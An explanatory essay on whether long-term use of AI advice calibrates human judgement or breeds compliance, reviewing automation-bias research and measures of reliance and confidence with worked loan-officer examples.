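# Long-term reliance on AI and human judgement: calibration or compliance?

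## What are the two accounts, and how do their predictions differ?

Many people now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems every working day but make the final decisions themselves. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has marked a spot, or an analyst may ask a chatbot whether an argument is sound. Researchers mostly study whether such advice improves the decision at hand. Another question is how months or years of advice affect the recipient's judgement.

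According to the calibration account, sustained use teaches people how reliable they and the AI are, case by case, so that their confidence in themselves and their trust in the AI come to match that reliability. According to the compliance account, sustained use makes people accept the AI's answers, its confidence or its framing of the question, whether or not these are right. Both accounts describe change over time, so observing someone's behaviour at a single point does not by itself support either.

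### A loan officer who nearly always agrees

Small-business lending shows why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) describes a lender that let its AI decide on loans alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought its loan officers back in. The AI now recommends whether to approve each loan, and the amount, interest rate and term. The officer makes the decision and may override the recommendation.

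Imagine an officer who has worked this way for a year. At first she overrode one recommendation in five, and now she overrides one in twenty. Suppose that in her last 400 applications the AI was right about whether to lend in 380 cases and wrong in 20. Perhaps she has learned which cases the AI gets wrong (seasonal businesses, say), and she overrides exactly those 20 recommendations. Or perhaps she has stopped looking closely and overrides one in twenty more or less at random, in which case she accepts 361 of the good recommendations and 19 of the bad ones. Either way she has agreed with the AI 380 times out of 400. But the careful officer has made no mistakes, while the careless one has made 38, more than the 20 she would have made by accepting every recommendation.

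The numbers are invented, but researchers face the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and points out that people who follow a highly accurate system may perform well while "merely complying" with it. Researchers cannot tell from a count of agreements which ones were deserved, or even which ones the AI caused. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first decision already matched the advice. Our officer's agreement may have risen simply because she got better at lending and now reaches the right answer before she sees the AI's advice.

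Some evidence suggests that unexamined agreement occurs among real lenders. In a field experiment that the researcher Tian Lu describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. If the officers had already been sorting good advice from bad, the encouragement should have made little difference. But the result does not show whether long use had made the officers less critical or whether they had started out that way.

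A third version of the officer deliberately accepts all 400 recommendations because she knows that the AI errs once in twenty cases, that she errs more often, and that she cannot spot its errors. This policy is sensible, but whether it is calibration or compliance depends on what she would do if the AI got worse. The AI company Anthropic draws a similar line in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model Claude should behave. The document describes depending on a source one cannot check as healthy if the source is reliable and the trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability". The officer's trust is therefore warranted if she would notice a decline and rely on the AI less, even though she shows no skill at telling one recommendation from another. If she would carry on accepting everything, she is complying, although her behaviour would look the same until the AI got worse.

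### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people and automated machinery, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which may not match their trust. For example, an officer may distrust the software but follow it anyway because she has to write a page of justification for each override.

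Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Lee and See give examples of both from before modern AI. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Reliance is calibrated when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice more often than chance or a blanket rule would. The careless officer above fails this standard completely because she accepts 95% of the good recommendations and 95% of the bad ones.

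"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature, and the calibration account needs both. Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a person is and how often that person is right. If a loan officer is well calibrated and says she is 80% sure on each of 50 applications, she should be right on about 40 of them. The second meaning is the match between a person's trust in the automation and what it can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their terms, trust has poor resolution if it barely differs between a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. It has high functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions, as when an officer trusts the AI on default risk but not on the length of the loan.

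These two kinds of calibration depend on each other in practice. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that deciding when to defer to an AI and when to override it is itself a judgement of probability, and so depends on a person's confidence calibration. Suppose our officer knows that the AI is right about restaurants eight times in ten, but believes that she is right nine times in ten when she is actually right six times in ten. She will override the AI on restaurants and do worse as a result, even though her view of the AI is accurate. The calibration account therefore predicts that people learn how reliable their own judgement is, as well as how reliable the AI is.

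Human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines) has long used "compliance" much more narrowly than the compliance account does. In studies of alarms, an operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds, and relies by taking no precautions while it stays silent. In the compliance account, the word means acceptance that does not depend on whether the AI is right, which can happen in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, without any alarm or instruction.

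### What a person can comply with

A person can accept the AI's answer, its confidence or its framing, and these do not have to go together.

The answer, such as "approve" or "reject", or "malignant" or "benign", is the simplest of the three. It is also the easiest to study, because an experimenter can usually tell whether it was correct.

A change in confidence is harder to see than a change in answer. Suppose an AI recommends approving a loan and shows 97% confidence. The loan officer might have approved it anyway, but with enough doubt to ask for another year of accounts. If the figure removes that doubt, she has adopted the AI's certainty without changing her answer. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) treats the AI's confidence and the person's self-confidence as separate quantities, either of which can be miscalibrated. So a person can become too certain by relying on an overconfident system,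 or can adopt a level of confidence that fits the AI's accuracy but not their own.

Framing means the options, categories, considerations and wording used to present a question. The lender's AI presents each application as a choice of amount, rate and term. The officer can override all three numbers and still never ask whether the business needs a loan. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbots also affect choices this way, by mentioning considerations that draw people's attention to features of a problem they would otherwise have neglected. This may well help people, but it may also bias them, since attention given to one feature is not available for another. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, add that people find it harder to notice and question an influence that works before they start to deliberate. I expect compliance,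 if it exists, to last longest in framing, because the officer can't learn from a loan's outcome which question she failed to ask.

In a stronger form of the compliance account, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it as their own without noticing that they have done so. Nave and other researchers call this "cognitive surrender". In remarks to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which takes over one piece of arithmetic while the person still directs the reasoning.

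The two accounts can both be true. One officer may learn the AI's weaknesses while a colleague stops checking its answers. A single officer may also judge well which answers to trust but accept the AI's framing without question. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that users range from treating AI as an instrument to deferring to it almost totally, and that the relationship varies with task, domain and expertise. In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), one strong team under-relied on its AI helpers while a weak team over-relied on them, and skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. These games show that people err in different directions, but not how months of working with AI would change their reliance on it.

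### Four tests

Ordinary agreement fits both accounts, so researchers have to create situations in which the accounts predict different behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, use simple mathematical models to show how small the difference in predictions can otherwise be. In their model of growing automation bias (the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own checking), past exposure raises the chance of agreement whether the advice is right or wrong. In their model of calibrated reliance, exposure raises the chance of agreement when the advice is right and lowers it by the same amount when the advice is wrong.

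If, for example, users initially agree with 80% of an AI's advice and exposure shifts that rate by 15 percentage points, the biased user ends up agreeing with 95% of all advice. The calibrated user agrees with 95% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the calibrated user's overall agreement is 93.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points below the biased user's. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.3 points. Overall agreement therefore becomes less useful for telling the two accounts apart as the AI becomes more accurate, and researchers have a greater need to introduce errors deliberately.

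| Test | What the experimenter does | Calibration account predicts | Compliance account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Makes the AI err on chosen cases | Experienced users reject more wrong advice than new users do, and still accept right advice | Experienced users accept wrong advice as often as new users do, or more often |
| Track record | Varies how accurate the AI has been | Trust and acceptance follow accuracy, and fall when the AI gets worse | Acceptance grows with use, at much the same pace whatever the accuracy |
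| Withdrawal | Takes the AI away after a period of use | People's confidence matches their unassisted accuracy | People keep the AI's confidence or repeat its characteristic errors |
| Framing | Assigns the AI's framing or slant at random and measures later judgement | Experienced users notice a slant and correct for it | Later judgements move towards the assigned slant, more so after longer use |

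No single test is decisive. A user who has grown suspicious of all advice will do very well at rejecting wrong advice, so the first row also covers responses to right advice. Wang and Baiocchi also model this pattern, as alert fatigue, in which each error a person sees makes them less likely to agree with later recommendations, including correct ones. This is a failure of calibration in the opposite direction from compliance.

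The track-record test has been in use the longest. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical method as manipulating how trustworthy a tool is and then measuring how much its users rely on it. The premise is that trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This test can distinguish the officer who accepts everything for good reason from the one who does so out of habit, but it cannot show whether either can spot an individual mistake.

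Framing is the hardest to score because there is often no correct framing to compare with. A person who changes her mind after an AI raises a consideration she had missed may have reasoned well. Random assignment helps because, if two groups face the same question and differ only in the slant they receive, a lasting difference between their judgements comes from the slant and not from the facts of the question.

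### Loss of skill

A person may also get worse at the task. Riva and colleagues distinguish the loss of practice, which happens when AI performs the effortful steps that build people's skills, from changes in how people judge their own competence and the system's reliability. They also distinguish deskilling, in which someone loses a competence they had, from never-skilling, in which a trainee never acquires it.

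Neither account clearly predicts whether people's unassisted judgement will decline. Suppose a loan officer's unassisted accuracy drops from 85% to 75% over two years and she knows it. She now defers to the AI more, and rightly so. Her confidence in herself and her trust in the AI are both accurate, so she is calibrated even though her own judgement has worsened. Another officer may accept whatever the AI recommends, yet still assess applications as well as ever when the system goes down for a day.

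Loss of skill can also look like compliance. The officer has to know what a sound recommendation looks like to catch a wrong one. If that knowledge fades, she will accept more errors, even if her attitude to the AI has not changed and she checks as conscientiously as before. A drop in accuracy after the AI is withdrawn is therefore weak evidence for the compliance account unless researchers also measure confidence or check whether people's answers repeat the AI's errors.

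Wang and Baiocchi distinguish two kinds of change. The habituation effect is the difference between assisted decisions at first use and after long use. The skilling effect is the difference in unassisted decisions between people who have used the AI and people who never have. It can be positive, since people may learn from the AI. A study that measures only one of these effects can miss the other.

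### Why duration matters

Trust, habit and skill may change at different speeds. A loan officer's trust in an AI tool may drop in an afternoon, after one embarrassing default. A habit of skipping the accounts and going straight to the recommendation plausibly takes weeks of repetition to form, and an experienced professional's skill may take months or years to fade. An hour-long experiment could detect the change in trust but miss the changes in habit and skill. It could also get the direction of the long-term effect wrong, because a tool that helps on the first day may help less as people come to over-rely on it, and one that confuses people at first may become useful once they learn its limits.

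Most studies are not designed to detect this. Riva and colleagues find that most of the evidence on generative AI comes from measuring individuals over minutes to weeks. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated exposure. Their framework assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during a trial, but they acknowledge that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can change their behaviour as they accumulate context about a user. Over a year of use, a chatbot's reliability may therefore change, partly in response to the user, while she is learning how reliable it is.

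## How is the quality of someone's judgement and reliance measured?

To measure how advice affected a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Most experimenters ask the participant for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Psychologists developed this procedure, known as the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another (the "judge" is the person who decides). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first answer in this way.

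### How far does the person move?

When the answer is a number, the researcher can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a loan officer thinks a bakery can afford to borrow $40,000. The AI recommends $70,000, and she settles on $55,000. She has moved $15,000 of the $30,000 between her first answer and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it outright, and negative if she moves away from it. It is undefined if the advice matches her first answer.

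Whether a high weight is right depends on the advice. She should have moved all the way if the bakery could afford $70,000, and not at all if it could afford only $40,000. Over many loans, the best weight depends on how accurate she and the AI are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low, she will minimise her squared error with a weight equal to her own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. This weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the AI's typical error is half the size of hers. A rise in her average weight from 0.5 to 0.8 over a year could therefore reflect either calibration or compliance, and a researcher has to look at good and bad advice separately to tell which.

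### Switching and staying

This is easiest with yes-or-no questions. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, discard the four in which the first answer already matches the advice, since those cases reveal nothing about reliance. They then calculate two rates from the disagreements:

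- The switching rate (they call it "relative AI reliance") is how often people change to the right answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.
- The staying rate ("relative self-reliance") is how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

A low switching rate means under-reliance, and a low staying rate means over-reliance. Ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used an older approach, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. This includes answers from people who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice and stuck to it, even if they would have ignored the AI anyway.

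Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates on 200 people, who each judged in one online session whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict, the switching rate was 30% and the staying rate was 72%. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well.

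Participants barely distinguished between cases where they should have switched to the AI's answer and cases where they should not have. They switched in 30% of the cases where they should have. They kept a correct answer 72% of the time, so they also switched in 28% of the cases where they should not have. Mostly they were just reluctant to switch. If they had decided at random, their rates of correctly switching and correctly staying would add up to about 100%, and the actual total was only slightly higher. Other participants, who also saw which words in the review had influenced the AI, correctly switched 39% of the time and correctly stayed 69% of the time. This suggests that they distinguished the cases slightly better, although the rise in switching was only borderline significant.

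A single score that combines how often people accept correct advice with how often they override wrong advice can hide how well they do on each. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance, so there was no sign that the explanations helped them catch the AI's errors.

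### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate discrimination from reluctance. Psychologists use it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, in which one listener may do better than another because she has sharper ears, or may simply say "yes" more often. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements with an AI. Accepting right advice counts as a hit, so the hit rate H is the switching rate. Accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate F is one minus the staying rate. Then:

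sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means she tends to accept advice, and a positive c means she tends to reject it, whatever its quality.

For the hotel reviews without explanations, the group averages give a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of about 0.56. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. Each person judged between about ten and 504 cases. When advice contradicted their first answer, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.43, which indicates some ability to tell good advice from bad, and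 a c of about 0.63, which indicates a strong tendency to stick with the first answer. Pooled figures like these do not show whether either measure changed with practice.

If people become better calibrated with experience, their sensitivity must rise, at least if they are to judge the AI case by case. If they become more compliant, their bias should move towards acceptance while their sensitivity stays flat or falls.

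Accuracy alone cannot tell these changes apart. Berger and colleagues assume that people never abandon an answer the AI agrees with, and that the two make their mistakes independently. If the person is right with probability P and the AI with probability A, the accuracy of the final decisions is:

PA + P(1 − A)(1 − F) + (1 − P)AH

The terms cover the cases where both were right, where the person rightly kept her own answer, and where she rightly switched to the AI's. Suppose an officer is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time. If she keeps her answer and switches at the rates in the pooled data, her final decisions are right 71% of the time. If she always accepts the AI's answer, they are right 90% of the time, although her sensitivity is zero. In a similar case among the ten datasets, participants were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews (51%), while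 the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done much better by taking more of its advice.

An AI tool can also bias the decision itself. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two forensic analysts use different AI tools to pick out suspects from thousands of files. A tool might change how much evidence an analyst requires before naming someone, and the usual measures of accuracy and agreement would not reveal this change.

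### Three officers who are equally often right

The measures so far concern what people decide. Confidence calibration needs measures of its own.

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For each answer, a person states her confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The score for that answer is the squared difference between her confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Her overall score is the average across all her answers, and lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

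Suppose three loan officers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each judge 100 applications and get 70 right. Ana always says she is 90% sure. Ben always says 70%. Carla says 90% on 50 applications and gets 45 of them right. She says 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right.

Ana's score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25. Ben's is (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) ÷ 100 = 0.21. Carla's is (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.17.

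In 1973 Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, showed how to split the score into parts that explain such differences:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and how often they are right at that level of confidence. Despite the name, a lower number is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often they are right at each level of confidence and how often they are right overall, so it is high when their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers, and for all three officers it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

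*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* sets out the algebra behind the split. If someone states confidence p on a group of answers and gets a share q of them right, her average score for the group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over all the groups, the first term is reliability and the second is uncertainty minus resolution.

| | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
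|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: always 90% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben: always 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Carla: 90% or 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Ana would only need to learn that she is right 70% of the time to be perfectly calibrated, like Ben, but she still wouldn't know which of her answers to doubt. To be like Carla, she would have to learn to tell easy applications from hard ones. That skill is more useful when an AI disagrees with her, because she would know when to keep her own answer.

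Ana might also come to report the same confidence as Ben without learning anything about herself, by copying an AI that happens to display 70%. Participants in *As Confidence Aligns* did tend to drift towards the AI's level of confidence. Even Carla's pattern is weak evidence of skill if the AI showed her its confidence on each application, since she could have copied that confidence as well as the answers. A fall in someone's Brier score after months of AI use therefore does not favour the calibration account until researchers know which part of the score fell and whether it stays down without the AI.

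### Other measures of confidence

Many studies report the expected calibration error instead. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a weighted average over bins of answers grouped by stated confidence. Each bin contributes the absolute gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, and bins with more answers get more weight. Ana's error is 0.20. Ben's and Carla's are both 0, so this measure doesn't show the difference between them.

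Ma and colleagues also wanted a measure for single decisions, because people decide case by case whether to take advice. They label a person overconfident on any case where she was highly confident and wrong. This helps trace particular mistakes, but it can be unfair to someone like Ben. If 70% counts as high confidence, he is labelled overconfident on 30 applications, even though someone who is 70% confident should be wrong on 30 out of 100.

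Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which someone is more confident when right than when wrong. One measure is the probability that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana and Ben score 50%, which is no better than chance, and Carla scores 74%. But Carla would still score 74% if she said 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 50%, and she would then be badly overconfident. Because the score depends on how her confidence ranks her answers and not on how high it is, researchers also need to report a measure of calibration.

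*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people may make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one, if the less accurate AI's confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are right.

Even when two judges have the same calibration and resolution, which one has better judgement can depend on the decision being made. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes two perfectly calibrated judges with identical resolution. Judge A says 0% on a sixth of cases, 100% on another sixth and 50% on the rest. Judge B says about 21% on half the cases and 79% on the other half. A doctor who treats every patient with more than a 25% chance of disease does better with judge A, while a doctor whose threshold is 50% does better with judge B.

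### The first answer may change the final one

Weight of advice and the switching and staying rates all require a first answer, and asking for one may change how people behave. In ordinary work an officer often sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, but in the laboratory she has to form a view first every time. This is much like "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept advice, which Raees and Papangelis list among the few methods that have improved reliance in experiments. If long use leads people to stop thinking for themselves, as the compliance account predicts, a procedure that makes them think on every trial may hide the effect.

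Researchers can compare groups instead of asking each person for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. When a dataset had no first answers, Berger and colleagues took the share of unassisted people who disagreed with the AI on a case and calculated how much smaller that share was among people who saw the advice. If 40% of unassisted people disagree and 30% of assisted people do, the advice has persuaded a quarter of those who would otherwise have disagreed. This method describes a group, so it cannot show whether one person has become more discerning over a year. Berger and colleagues also set this proportion to zero wherever people had moved away from the AI's answer, so the estimate cannot capture people reacting against advice.

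Discarding the cases of initial agreement can also hide the effects of long-term reliance. Suppose that after a year our officer has picked up the AI's habits, including its tendency to misjudge seasonal businesses. She now makes the AI's mistakes before she sees its advice. Both rates exclude those cases, so she may look no more compliant than on her first day.

Measuring one person's reliance or confidence takes many cases. Our officer saw only 20 wrong recommendations in her 400 applications. If she would have been right on 16 of those by herself, her staying rate is based on only 16 cases, with a margin of error of around 20 percentage points either way. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by making the AI wrong half the time and giving no feedback during the main task that would have revealed it. Over months of real work, people would notice so many errors and would be right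 to trust the system less. Estimating how miscalibrated one person's confidence is often takes 100 judgements or more, so it is hard to track month by month.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is easier than observing their behaviour, but their answers are a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. A questionnaire about trust also can't show whether people should have followed the advice.

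Measuring this quality requires knowing the right answer, which researchers often don't have in practice. A lender finds out whether the loans it made were repaid, but never whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Raees and Papangelis point out that most reliance measures come from tasks in which people accept or reject an answer that is either right or wrong, while the output of generative AI often can't be classified that way. For example, a chatbot's draft letter to a customer may be right in some respects and clumsy in others, and a person can accept only part of it.

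*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home, and changes her mind after reading the reply. If she rated her inclination from 0 to 100 before and after, and the chatbot's recommendation could be placed on the same scale, a researcher could calculate her weight of advice. But without a correct answer, no one could say whether she had over-relied, or compute her switching and staying rates, Brier score or metacognitive sensitivity. Researchers could still run a framing test, or ask her whether the decision felt like her own, though she might say yes even if her judgement had followed the chatbot's slant.

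## What did research on automation bias establish?

Psychologists first studied automation bias in cockpits and flight simulators, where an experimenter who programs the flight always knows the right answer. By the 1990s, flight computers were choosing fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults as well as flying the plane. The aviation industry had brought them in largely to reduce human error. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who worked with NASA, thought the computers might also cause new errors and described two kinds.

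An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The crew of the Royal Majesty made this error when they did not notice for a day that the ship was drifting off course. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contradictory information. A loan officer makes this error when she approves a bad loan because the AI recommended it.

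### An hour in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student flew eight simulated flights, which took about 67 minutes in all. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 of these events.

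Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although their screens showed the correct reading. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

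Although the students relied on the aid too much, it improved their performance overall. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct and about six fewer where it was wrong or silent. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping only if it had failed on about one event in five.

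### Why people stop checking

In a 2010 review, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation based on attention. Someone with several tasks gives most attention to the ones that need it, and a task that a machine performs well seems to need little. Each time she skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she learns that skipping is safe. Researchers call the resulting lack of monitoring "complacency". Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. They also concluded that both occur in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

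Steady reliability makes complacency worse. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand for four half-hour sessions while an automated system monitored for engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at detecting the faults it missed.

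Attention can also fail when a person does look. *Automation bias*, a simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots often "remembered" seeing cues they expected but that had not been there. A pilot who makes this mistake may sincerely report that he checked.

Checking less is often sensible. Suppose a full check costs $50 of a loan officer's time and a bad loan costs the bank $10,000. If the AI wrongly recommends approval in one of every 20 cases, each check saves $500 on average and is worth doing. If the rate is one in 1,000, each check saves an average of only $10, less than it costs. An officer who checks less as the AI proves reliable may therefore be well calibrated.

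But if she skips checks, she also misses errors that would give her reason to start checking again. Suppose the AI errs on five loans in 100 and she checks one recommendation in five. On average, she will find one of the five errors. Unless she remembers how few recommendations she checked, she may conclude that the AI is 99% accurate when it is 95% accurate. She might learn of other errors when borrowers default, but perhaps not for years. The calibration account assumes that people learn from the AI's mistakes, but they can only learn from the ones they discover.

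### From cockpits to clinics

In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt looked for the same errors in 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields, focusing on software that advises clinicians. They estimated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Goddard's thesis gives the figures behind this estimate, which come from only four trials. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the software and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The cases were evidently hard, and the wrong advice added about 12 percentage points to the error rate. In other studies, clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing the advice. Few of the healthcare studies stated how often the software was right, so readers can't judge how much reliance on it would have been reasonable.

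Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 more recent experiments with 19,774 participants. Expertise in the task was the most consistent protection against automation bias, but it was only partial. In one study of electrocardiograms, a wrong automated diagnosis cut cardiology fellows' accuracy from 85% to 42% and other doctors' accuracy from 86% to 27%.

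A 2023 experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues shows the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes its design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

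| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm because they compare scores after wrong suggestions with scores after correct ones, and a radiologist working alone would presumably have scored somewhere in between. With correct suggestions, inexperienced readers did almost as well as very experienced ones, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have concluded that experience hardly mattered.

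Doctors also accept errors from a chatbot when consulting it is optional. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each case came with an optional diagnosis from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six diagnoses.

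Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors who received only unaltered diagnoses averaged 84.9%, and those who received some altered ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. It may have been larger among doctors who read the erroneous diagnoses, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial does not show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), shows that both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial also does not show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

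Some researchers have looked for automation bias and not found it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide which teacher's contract to end, using a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* recounts that participants in all three studies were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm. Romeo and Conti add that participants followed low scores more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, so they seem to have accepted advice that fitted their prejudices.

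This result conflicts with the clinical trials less than it seems to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert, while the clinical trials tested whether people accept wrong advice that they could have caught. Someone who defers equally to a human expert and a computer has no special bias towards machines, but still accepts the computer's mistakes. The compliance account depends only on people accepting such mistakes. The findings about prejudice are harder to reconcile with it, because they suggest that people accept advice selectively, although for bad reasons.

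### Trust, attention, effort or responsibility?

Researchers have proposed at least four reasons why people accept a machine's errors, and each predicts something different about when they will do so.

Excessive trust can't fully explain automation bias, because people who underestimate a machine's accuracy also accept its mistakes. Students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid was correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Romeo and Conti describe a similar mismatch among radiologists, who rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI but relied on it anyway. Trust still has some influence. In a dermatology study in the same review, it accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI.

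If limited attention causes automation bias, errors should increase when other tasks compete for that attention. The 1993 experiment supports this, since participants monitored the engine well when they had nothing else to do. But the doctors who read heart traces and mammograms had no other task at the same time. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found automation bias also occurs in single tasks, and becomes more likely as the machine's output gets harder to verify.

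A wish to save effort could also explain that finding. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) separated effort from trust in an online fact-checking experiment. When the AI was confident, people put less effort into checking the claim themselves. Yet they gave the AI's prediction too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. Someone can therefore check too little without trusting the AI too much.

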